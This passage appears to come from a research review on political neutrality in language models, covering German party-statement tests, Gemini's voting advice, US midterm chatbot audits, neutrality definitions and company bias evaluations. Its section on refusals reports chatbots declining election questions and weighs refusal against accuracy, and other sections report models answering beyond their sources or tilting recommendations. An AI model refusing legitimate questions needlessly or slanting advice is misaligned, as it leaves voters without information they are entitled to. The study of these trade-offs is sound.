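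The averages understate how far faithfulness and calibration fell, because they include impartiality, which hardly fell. Impartiality scored 98% overall. If it stayed at that level when the evidence was contradictory, the other two must have averaged only about 71%.

The vague passages resemble ordinary campaign language. The clear version of the Christian Democrats' position on Ukraine opens with their support for military aid. The vague version calls peace in Europe a top priority that requires resolute action in line with fundamental values, but doesn't mention whether the party would send weapons. The models pointed out this kind of gap in only 61% of their answers, and 24% of the answers included claims that weren't in the source.

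When the two passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often reported the first as the party's position and ignored the second. Claude mentioned both but didn't fully describe either. In the German test, the first passage usually matched the party's real position, so the models may have preferred it because it came first or because it fitted their prior knowledge. The preference didn't appear in the Dutch test.

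GPT passed every check when there was no evidence, because it always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that they had no source but often answered from memory anyway, which lowered their scores to 83% and 74%. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real stance 93% of the time, and Qwen's 79% of the time. *Polistemics* counts all these answers as failures of calibration. This is strict, because a voter may prefer an answer that is right 93% of the time to no answer. At that rate, answering does more good than harm unless a wrong answer does over 13 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is just under four times. Both models would probably be less accurate on positions that parties adopted after the models' training ended.

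The high score with false evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because the models earned it by confidently reporting a position the party doesn't hold. A model that warned the voter of a mismatch between the passage and the party's known views would have lost points for using outside knowledge. The result shows that models follow their sources, which is what a voter wants if the source is genuine, but it also means they will spread false claims from a document someone has planted online.

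### Gaps between parties

When the evidence was clear, the German parties' scores ranged from 94% to 99%. Most parties had only 38 statements, so differences of that size may be due to chance. Across the six conditions, the average gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring party was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen.

The largest gaps appeared when the evidence was poor. Without a source, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, the left-wing party, than on the other parties, because it answered questions about Die Linke from memory much more often. In the Dutch test, it did the same with the Socialist Party on the left and Geert Wilders's Freedom Party on the far right, so the pattern doesn't follow a left–right divide. The models also tended to merge contradictory passages about the BSW into a compromise that neither passage supported. The BSW is a German party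 founded in 2024 that combines left-wing economic policy with restrictions on immigration.

The researchers suspect that a model with extensive knowledge of a party relies on that knowledge too readily, while a model with little knowledge may fail to detect that the evidence conflicts. They inferred this from the pattern of errors and didn't measure the models' knowledge directly. Whether or not this explanation is right, these models would appear almost perfectly even-handed in an audit that supplies clear sources, but voters often ask about issues on which no clear source exists.

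### Softening party language

The models' weakest point on impartiality was softening, in which an answer keeps a party's stance but makes its language milder. Between 9% and 17% of answers softened the source, depending on which judge assessed them.

GPT softened language the most. Among the parties, the far-right AfD lost the most intensity and the centre-left SPD the least, with Die Linke also standing out. The researchers think that the models pull all parties towards a moderate tone, so the parties furthest from that tone lose the most. It isn't clear whether softening helps or hurts the AfD. Someone put off by its language would see the party as milder than it is, while a supporter wouldn't see part of what sets it apart.

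To test whether the party's name contributed, the researchers replaced it with a label such as "Party A" and left the evidence unchanged. The AfD's score for softening improved more than any other party's, and GPT recovered part of its shortfall. The name therefore accounts for some of the effect, as it did when models labelled the Austrian statements. Asking for answers in English also narrowed the gaps considerably. But anonymous labels didn't change softening this way in the Dutch test, so the German finding may not hold elsewhere.

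When the evidence was vague, replacing party names with anonymous labels made the answers slightly more faithful and better calibrated for most parties, which suggests that the models had been filling gaps with what they knew about the party. For the BSW, GPT and Qwen did worse without the name. A voter has to name a party to ask about it, but a chatbot could hide the name while it writes the answer from the source and restore it afterwards, although the BSW results show that this wouldn't improve the answers for every party.

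The amount of softening is uncertain because the researchers compared the answers with the rewritten passages rather than the parties' original words. The rewriting had roughly doubled the frequency of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical", so a model that toned a passage down to the party's original level could fail the check. But passages that grew more in the rewriting weren't more likely to fail. The differences between parties also remained among passages that had grown by similar amounts, so the ranking of the parties is more trustworthy than the percentages.

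Three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, judged the answers. Each answered yes-or-no questions about every answer, and the majority decided. They agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer praised or condemned a party, but were unanimous on softening only 76% of the time. No people checked their verdicts. If the judges share the tested models' standard for a normal political tone, they will miss some softening, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. The scoring also treats a small unsupported detail and an invented policy as equal failures.

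### Gemini's advice to German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini 3 Flash's party recommendations using a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The model received these six numbers for each person, but not their age, gender, education or past vote, and had to name one party without an explanation.

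Atkinson and Saproza compared the advice with a standard model of the kind that voting advice applications use. It measures how well a party fits a voter as

fit = −Σ (importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

and recommends the party with the highest fit, which is zero if the two agree on everything. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which country specialists place parties on similar scales.

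For just over half of the respondents, Gemini named a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. For about a third it named the party they had chosen, and for just over 12% (more than 700 people) it named a worse fit. The average improvement equaled moving about 1.5 points closer on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted improvement was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

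Gemini agreed with the standard model for 68% of respondents, but it recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, while the standard model recommended it to 19%. Only 15% had voted for the party. Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% of the standard model's, and Gemini hardly ever recommended the BSW. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people the standard model had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Gemini mostly recommended the SPD to people the standard model had matched with Die Linke.

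When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the test, 85% of respondents got the same party as before, and the totals barely changed. The tilt is therefore stable, although about one person in seven would have got different advice the second time.

### The standard model as a yardstick

Whether Gemini's advice was biased depends on whether the standard model is neutral. The model treats all parties alike, but several of its choices affect them differently. Two voters who agree on taxes, immigration and climate may differ on Ukraine, pensions or rents. Someone who voted for Die Linke because of its housing policy counts as a poor match if another party is closer on those three issues. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people vote for many other reasons, so "better fit" doesn't mean that half the electorate made a mistake.

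The party positions are also experts' judgments, whereas the Wahl-O-Mat uses the parties' own answers. Experts may place a party according to what they think it wants instead of what it publishes, as the comparison of manifestos with expert surveys showed for decentralization. If Gemini places the Christian Democrats at a more moderate position on immigration than the experts do, it will recommend the AfD to more of their potential voters, even with the same formula.

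The formula, which rewards closeness, is also a choice. Some political scientists argue that people prefer the party that takes their side most strongly. A simple version of this directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of the scale, here 6, by the party's distance from it, and weights the result by the issue's importance. Parties on the voter's side gain points and those on the opposite side lose them. In this invented example, higher numbers mean less immigration, lower taxes and putting growth before climate protection.

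| | Immigration | Taxes | Climate | Weighted distance | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's position | 9 | 6 | 8 | | |
| Importance to the voter | 5 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Centre-right party | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 38 |
| Far-right party | 11 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 91 |

The standard model recommends the centre-right party because its position is closer to the voter's, and the directional rule recommends the far-right party because it takes the voter's side more strongly. Neither rule favours a party by name. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have used something like the directional rule, which would explain why it moved Christian Democrat matches to the AfD. But the rule should also have moved some left-wing voters from the SPD to Die Linke, and Gemini did the reverse.

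Another of their suggestions fits both shifts better. The AfD attracts enormous media attention, while Die Linke and the BSW are smaller and probably appear less often in training data. Gemini may have named the party it most readily associates with a set of views. A left-leaning slant is an unlikely cause, because it wouldn't have led Gemini to recommend the AfD so often.

The standard model is best treated as a transparent rule to compare with Gemini's opaque one. It can't show that Gemini's advice was wrong for a particular person, and Gemini could never beat it, because the same formula determines both the best possible choice and how well each choice fits. But Gemini's departures from the model were large and always hurt the same small parties, and neither the voters nor the parties could find out why. Even someone who rejects the model as a standard could reasonably object to that.

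### Chatbots in the 2026 US midterms

Tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 mostly examined factual questions about voting, and their results differ widely. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on questions about registration, dates, postal voting and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained an error. Early in 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses from three states, but at least 79 of those were only lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong.

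Correct answers could still be incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. This matters for neutrality because voters who rely on an answer can't compare or choose candidates it leaves out, and lesser-known candidates are probably left out most often.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used harder questions and a stricter standard. They asked six models about voting rules in ten states, many of which had recently changed their laws, and counted an answer as deficient if an omission could cause someone to lose their vote. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, ranging from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5, and about 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. This gap can disadvantage a party whose supporters more often ask in Spanish,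 even though a mistake about a deadline isn't partisan in itself.

Chatbots had even more trouble with personalized voter guides. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 guides written by chatbots. The chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. A guide for the wrong district can be useless even if it describes every candidate fairly. Wilkins also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of US voters reported using a chatbot for election information.

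The choice of sources is a separate problem, because an answer can be accurate and still repeat one side's talking points. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a *Politico* magazine article by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked seven chatbots questions based on recent coverage by 12 partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, six on each side. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

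The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts think this may have more to do with how much the sites publish than with political preference, since the left-leaning ones post far more often. If so, a chatbot with no political preference would still give voters more left-leaning material, and whoever publishes the most would gain influence over its answers. The questions were about topics that these sites had covered, so the combined 48.2% doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Each chatbot answered only 24 questions, so the ranking from ChatGPT (70.8%) to Grok (29.2%) is imprecise.

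Chatbots did better when the task was to reject a false story, which doesn't require noticing that a true one comes from a partisan website. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked the propaganda about three quarters of the time. When de la Fuente and colleagues put misleading claims about election administration into their questions, no model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time.

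There is much less evidence on recommendations of US candidates. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that members of a team studying chatbots' election answers considered it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. The midterm figures on voting rules and sources cannot replace a test like the German one, in which the voter's preferences are known and the advice can be compared with a published rule.

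### What refusal protects and withholds

A chatbot can refuse to discuss an election at all, decline only to recommend a vote, or abstain when it lacks evidence. Calibration requires abstaining when evidence is lacking, but the other two are policies that a company chooses. Atkinson and Saproza quote OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users explicitly asked. The models they tried usually did recommend candidates when pressed.

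If millions of people ask the same model which party to vote for, a tilt like Gemini's could move votes without anyone noticing, and neither voters nor parties can inspect the rule behind its recommendations. Refusing to recommend a party removes that risk and stops a company from using its model to favour one. But it also withholds help from people with little education or interest in politics, who benefited most in the German test. Those people are also the least likely to use a voting advice application instead.

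Refusing to describe parties is harder to justify. Macdonald (2026) reports that a voting advice chatbot had large effects on participants' knowledge in three experiments with nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports another experiment, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased and reported a stronger intention to vote. Their ratings don't prove that the information was unbiased, since few users could have noticed a softened position or a missing candidate.

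NewsGuard's audits of chatbots' answers to controversial news questions illustrate the trade-off between refusing to answer and repeating false claims, although the audits are from 2024 and 2025 and didn't focus on voting. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to the NewsGuard text in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

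| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated a false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

When chatbots stopped refusing questions, they gave more false answers and also more sound ones. The end of refusals explains only part of the rise in false answers, because the share of false answers among the questions they did answer also rose, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Whether the later chatbots served people better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

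People who get no answer look for one elsewhere, and what they find may not be neutral. In February 2026, Google began replacing many of its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. States United found that the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of responses that recommended an official state election website fell from 55.6% to zero. With links, Google avoided the risk of making mistakes in its own words, but voters had to work out which ones to trust.

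A chatbot can also treat parties unequally by declining to discuss one party's record while answering the same question about its rival, even if everything it says is true. In a mild example, Qwen answered from memory more often about Die Linke than about other parties.

A chatbot that describes and compares all the parties but declines to recommend one withholds the least information for the protection it gains. Referring voters to an outside source can reduce some of the remaining risk. When users ask Claude about elections, Anthropic displays a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with local voting information. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so it stays correct even if the answer is wrong. For questions about German parties, a link to the Wahl-O-Mat would let voters check the chatbot's account against the parties' own words.

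## Rival definitions of neutrality and where they conflict

Two people can agree that a model's account of the parties is accurate and still disagree about whether it is neutral, because they use different definitions. Five definitions are worth comparing:

- Party-blindness: the same text gets the same output whichever party's name is attached to it.
- Equal error rates: recall and the false positive rate are the same for every party.
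- Equal results: the model gives each label to the same share of every party's statements.
- Faithfulness: every label is the one the codebook requires for that text, and every summary reports what the speaker said.
- Acceptance: people on all sides accept the output as fair. A test of this needs a threshold, such as a majority of each party's supporters.

Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 statements in a campaign, and 100 of A's and 300 of B's are hostile according to the codebook. A newspaper uses a model to label the statements and publishes each party's share of hostile ones. The correct report is 10% for A and 30% for B.

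| Definition | Allows the correct report? | Allows a false report? |
|---|---|---|
| Party-blindness | yes | yes |
| Equal error rates | only from a model that makes no mistakes | yes |
| Equal results | no | yes |
| Faithfulness | yes | no |
| Acceptance | only if both sides accept it | yes, if both sides accept it |

Equal results is the only definition that always rules out the correct report. A model can meet it by reporting 20% for both parties, which means labelling 100 of A's harmless statements hostile and missing 100 of B's hostile ones. It can also report 10% for both by missing 200 of B's. Any equal figure requires at least 200 wrong labels. The definition makes more sense for distributing something, such as speaking time, than for measuring something.

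Party-blindness allows a correct report as long as only the name changes and the text stays the same. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) goes further, saying that a chatbot asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a similar sentiment to the one it expresses about Barack Obama. That is reasonable for feelings, but if the question is how often each party used hostile language, giving the same answer for both would amount to requiring equal results.

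Unless a model makes no mistakes, equal error rates for both parties make the measured gap between them smaller than the true gap.

If a report is neutral only when most supporters of each party consider it fair, a correct report can fail the test. This would happen if 85% of party A's supporters but only 30% of party B's considered it fair. The sentence "Both parties used hostile language" might satisfy both groups, and it is true, but it omits the main finding, that one party was more hostile. If B's supporters will accept only a report that the parties were equally hostile, the definition requires a false report. Any party can then block an unwelcome result by persuading its supporters to reject it. It would be safer to ask both sides to approve the codebook before anyone sees the results.

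### Rating whether claims are true

Faithfulness is the only definition of neutrality that guarantees a correct report, but it is hardest to apply when a model rates the truth of politicians' claims. The text and the codebook are then not enough to determine the label, people may dispute the evidence, and rating a claim "false" comes close to calling the speaker a liar.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It gave "Mostly False" to former vice president Mike Pence's claim that US abortion law had more in common with China's and North Korea's than with western Europe's. A reader could accept all of PolitiFact's evidence and still prefer "Half True", because the rating depends on which features of the laws matter most.

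*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek reproduced PolitiFact's ratings. The main comparison used about 6,100 claims from 2007 to October 2024. The models saw each claim and the speaker's name, then chose one of the six ratings or "Not Enough Information".

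Without outside sources, the standard models had average F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and reasoning models did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a source. When given short summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the models improved their F1 scores by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

The improvement is less impressive because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The article about the claim was among the three closest matches 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the right verdict and copy it. Web search may have helped in the same way, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The study shows that models can use an existing fact-check, but not that they can rate a new claim from the evidence. The models tested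 date from early 2025 or before, so their low scores from memory probably don't apply to current models.

The study is weak evidence about neutrality. The prompt named the speaker, so a model could have relied on that person's reputation. The main results combine all speakers, so they don't show whether the models were harsher on one party.

The reference labels may not satisfy both sides either. DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT search models mostly cited reliable but left-leaning websites. They scored each site's leaning from −1 (only Democrats shared its links on Twitter) to 1 (only Republicans did), and PolitiFact scored about −0.3. A left-leaning audience could make Republicans less willing to accept a site's fact-checks as the standard, though it doesn't make the fact-checks wrong.

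### Which claims get checked

Even if fact-checkers' ratings were flawless, they wouldn't show which party makes more false claims, because fact-checkers choose what to check. They have good reasons to pick prominent, doubtful claims, but those claims don't represent everything a party says.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims checked | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| True claims checked | 18 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
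| Share of checked claims rated false | 53% | 36% |

Suppose two parties are equally truthful and every fact-check rating is correct. Party A can still look much less honest if fact-checkers check a smaller share of its true claims. They needn't have a political motive, since more of A's true claims may have been too obvious to be worth checking.

A model that reproduced every PolitiFact rating would be faithful and party-blind, with equal error rates, but a comparison of the parties based on those ratings would still be wrong. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) couldn't correct it, because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be selected for rating. A fair comparison would need a random sample of each party's factual claims, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a factual claim. PolitiFact's ratings are therefore much better evidence about individual claims than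 about parties.

### False claims about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models correct users who are wrong about a party's position. They took 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election and wrote questions that assumed the opposite of each party's position. They asked, for example, whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls between EU countries, although the AfD supports such controls.

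GPT-4o gave three answers to each of 882 questions that contained a false claim. Seven annotators judged whether each answer rejected the claim, went along with it or was too imprecise to classify.

| Party | Rejected | Went along | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 39.9% | 40.9% | 19.2% |
| SPD | 26.0% | 51.1% | 23.0% |
| CDU/CSU | 26.1% | 50.9% | 23.0% |
| AfD | 60.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% |

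GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD more than twice as often as false claims about the SPD or the CDU/CSU. Lachenmaier and colleagues write that this seems to confirm reports of a left-wing bias, but they leave open whether the model is biased against the AfD or reproduces people's habit of challenging controversial topics. GPT-4o also rejected false claims about Die Linke at a high rate, which fits the second explanation.

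GPT-4o was right to reject these claims, so it misrepresented the AfD less than any other party. The model wasn't neutral by the standard of equal error rates, and the other parties had more reason to complain than the AfD. It could meet that standard by correcting more false claims about the other parties or fewer about the AfD, but only the first change would make it more faithful.

Differences in knowledge explain at most part of the gap. The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly about each position six times. Where it was right all six times, it rejected the false claim in all three answers for 57% of the questions about the AfD and for 46% to 52% of those about the other parties. GPT-4o gave no consistently wrong answers about either the AfD or the CDU/CSU when asked directly, yet it treated false claims about them very differently.

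Lachenmaier and colleagues didn't analyse the answers to questions that contained true claims, so a model that contradicted every claim about the AfD would have scored 100% on this test. Without the error rate on true claims, it isn't clear whether GPT-4o was better at spotting falsehoods about the AfD or just more likely to contradict any claim about the party.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

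In each of these cases, someone had to choose the reference. Some people conclude that neutrality is impossible, and for coders the argument runs as follows:

1. Every codebook chooses categories and defaults.
2. No such choice is acceptable to people on all sides.
3. Therefore, no coder is neutral.

The label "populist" shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a codebook applies it only to statements that set ordinary people against an elite. A left-wing party attacks banks and billionaires in 30 statements and judges and officials in 5, and a right-wing party attacks the same groups with the counts reversed.

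| Who counts as the elite | Left-wing party | Right-wing party |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and officials | 5 populist statements | 30 populist statements |
| Banks and billionaires | 30 | 5 |
| Both | 35 | 35 |

Each of these definitions is defensible, and a coder who makes no errors will produce whichever result the codebook implies. Equal totals make the broad definition more neutral only if equal results are the right test of neutrality.

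If a party promises to issue fewer work visas and the codebook offers only "pro-immigrant" and "anti-immigrant", choosing "anti-immigrant" describes a policy about numbers as hostility towards people. The party's supporters would object to the label. Its opponents might reply that a party that always wants fewer immigrants deserves it, even if its language is polite.

Defaults matter as well. If the codebook tells coders to mark anything unclear as "neutral", a party that speaks vaguely will look moderate.

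The first premise is true, but the second is too strong. People disagree much more over some labels than others. Few would argue over whether a speech is about taxes. Even the dispute over "anti-immigrant" shrinks if the codebook has separate labels for wanting less immigration and for expressing hostility towards immigrants. Both sides could accept the first label for the visa promise, and readers could decide for themselves whether it deserves a harsher word.

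The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a coder is neutral only if everyone accepts the codebook. This is the acceptance definition, which gives every party a veto. Under the other definitions, a coder can neutrally apply a codebook that some people reject. For example, someone who thinks "elite" should include billionaires can still apply a narrower definition to both parties in the same way.

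Applying a slanted codebook carefully does little to make labels neutral. A codebook that labelled every call for higher taxes "economically reckless" could produce party-blind labels with no errors. A claim of neutrality should therefore always name the codebook. But the fact that some codebooks are slanted doesn't show that all codebooks are equally bad.

### The case for approximation

Fisher and colleagues defend a broader version of the impossibility argument. They define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. They argue that a position between left and right is still a political position, and that silence helps whichever side is stronger. Judging neutrality by consequences is difficult because outcomes are uncertain, and judging it by intention requires knowing what the decision-maker intended. Training data and human feedback also bias a model. Because its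 output is partly random, a model could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular answer.

Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it instead of giving up on it. They had chatbots and similar systems in mind, but the ideas have rough equivalents in labelling speeches, shown on the right.

| Approximation | In a chatbot | In labelling speeches |
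|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Leave the statement unlabelled |
| Avoidance | Give related facts without answering | Record the topic but not the stance |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Give a label under each rival codebook |
| Output transparency | Mark a slanted answer as slanted | Mark a disputed label as disputed |
| Uniform neutrality | Answer alike regardless of who asks or which side the topic concerns | Label alike whichever party is speaking |
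| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own views | Use each reader's preferred codebook |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known biases | Publish error rates for each party |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer systems with different slants | Compare labels from several models |

Fisher and colleagues also define each approximation formally. Uniform neutrality, for example, is

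M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's output for the input x, and K and L are two sets of background information, such as the user's location. If K and L are different party names beside the same speech, this is party-blindness.

These approximations of neutrality have drawbacks. Refusal is fair but unhelpful, and pluralism can give a weak claim the same standing as a strong one. Reflective neutrality, which adapts the output to the reader's politics, would be useless for research because readers with different politics would get different datasets.

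Progress towards a particular definition of neutrality can be measured. A model that changes 5% of its labels when the party's name changes is more party-blind than one that changes 20%. A serious objection to approximating neutrality overall is that it would need a single target, and the definitions conflict. In the two-party case, changing B's share from 30% to 25% moves the report closer to equal results and further from faithfulness, so it makes no sense to ask whether the new figure is more neutral overall.

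One objection that Fisher and colleagues discuss is that some forms of neutrality may be fully achievable. For example, it may be possible to justify political principles without assuming that one way of life is better than another, provided people accept underlying values such as tolerance. A codebook could meet a similar standard if researchers justified its definition of "elite" by their research question and not by which party it would embarrass.

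They also concede that neutrality may be undesirable. Some users prefer a chatbot with opinions, and if one side's information is less reliable, a balanced answer may have to include misinformation. The second point is a strong argument against using pluralism to rate whether claims are true.

Someone also has to decide which questions call for neutrality. When Fisher and colleagues tested their framework, they wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers to these questions. The researchers counted this as a departure from the desired response, though they counted it as a success on most other political questions.

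### How companies test their chatbots

AI companies have turned parts of these definitions into scores. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing sides. A model gets a high score for even-handedness if its two answers are similarly helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The test separately scores refusals and whether answers acknowledge opposing views.

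Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

The graders still didn't measure quite the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

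Even-handedness can conflict with faithfulness when the facts favour one side. Suppose one user asks for evidence that party A was more hostile in the campaign, and another asks the same about party B. An honest model can cite 100 hostile statements in the first answer and 300 in the second. To make the two answers equally strong, it would have to exaggerate A's hostility or leave out evidence of B's. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, but none of the three scores measures accuracy.

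OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written from five perspectives that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
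- refusing to answer without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138 on a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't show how often political answers are biased. The rule on coverage doesn't specify who decides which views are legitimate.

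Anthropic and OpenAI published these results in late 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Anthropic's test focuses on US politics and grades only one answer per request. OpenAI's detailed evaluation is in US English and leaves out web search, although the sources a chatbot finds can slant its answer. Neither test compares a model's labels with reference labels for each party, so a model could get a perfect score on both and still mistake a Green politician's sarcasm for hostility to migrants. The tests also don't check whether a summary of a debate leaves out some speakers.

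### What a measure of opinion slant captures

A larger independent test of chatbots has the same limit. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 212 political issues and 3,916 kinds of writing request, all taken from real conversations with chatbots. Wording each issue in neutral, positive and negative ways gave about 2.5 million possible prompts, such as a request for a blog post about AI regulation. They tested eight models from 2024 on 636,000 of them.

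With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini took the same position in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those, the position was clearly positive or negative. The eight models took very similar positions, which weakens the case for seeking neutrality by using a range of models. One of the largest differences concerned China's political system, which the Chinese model Qwen viewed more positively than the others did.

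Röttger and colleagues distinguish this issue bias from partisan bias, which requires a comparison with a party's positions. For 20 issues, they compared the models with US voters, using data from volunteers on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 of the 20. Being closer to Democrats didn't always mean matching their views. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, while all the models leaned clearly against it. The 20 issues may also not represent American politics as a whole.

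Slant is sometimes acceptable. Of the 212 issues, 25 are about crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, and almost nobody wants a chatbot to be neutral about those. People on different sides may also dispute which issues require neutrality.

*IssueBench* measures what a model tends to write when the user hasn't asked for a particular position, which matters to people who use a chatbot to draft an essay. It doesn't show how the model would label someone else's speech. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, but it could still correctly label a speech opposing such language as "against".

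Measuring slant can depend on how accurately a model labels text. Röttger and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight models they tested, label the position of every answer. On 500 answers that people had also labelled, its average F1 score was 0.77. Most of its mistakes were between "only" and "mostly" in favour, or between "only" and "mostly" against. It almost never confused the two sides, so the main findings are probably sound. But anyone measuring a model's opinions this way first has to check the labelling model's errors.

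### Ideological neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has made neutrality a condition for buying language models. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 sets two principles, and *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how agencies must apply them. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty, which is close to faithfulness. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

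Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the order gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of such a dogma. A definition of neutrality whose only named example comes from one side of politics is unlikely to be accepted by the other.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, made a new contract clause mandatory from October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the agency removed the list of principles and most references to them after two rounds of public comments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must supply documents and testing methods on request. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the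 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this phrase could mean very different things to different people.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper reports that the guidance makes compliance with the White House rules mandatory and provides contract templates that each part of the department can adapt. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

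The federal definition is narrow because it depends on intention. Qwen's misreading of the Greens in the German migration debates may not have been intended, in which case it wouldn't break the rule against intentionally encoded judgments. The truth-seeking principle might cover such errors, but OMB requires only general materials from every vendor, such as a usage policy, a description of the model and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for bias test results, and OMB's example is a test with paired political prompts, much like Anthropic's. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

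An agency might use a model to sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule into "for" and "against". OMB's memo covers that use because it applies to any language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it. But the vendor could supply everything on the basic list, and a good score on paired prompts, even if no one has checked whether the model misreads one side's comments more often than the other's.

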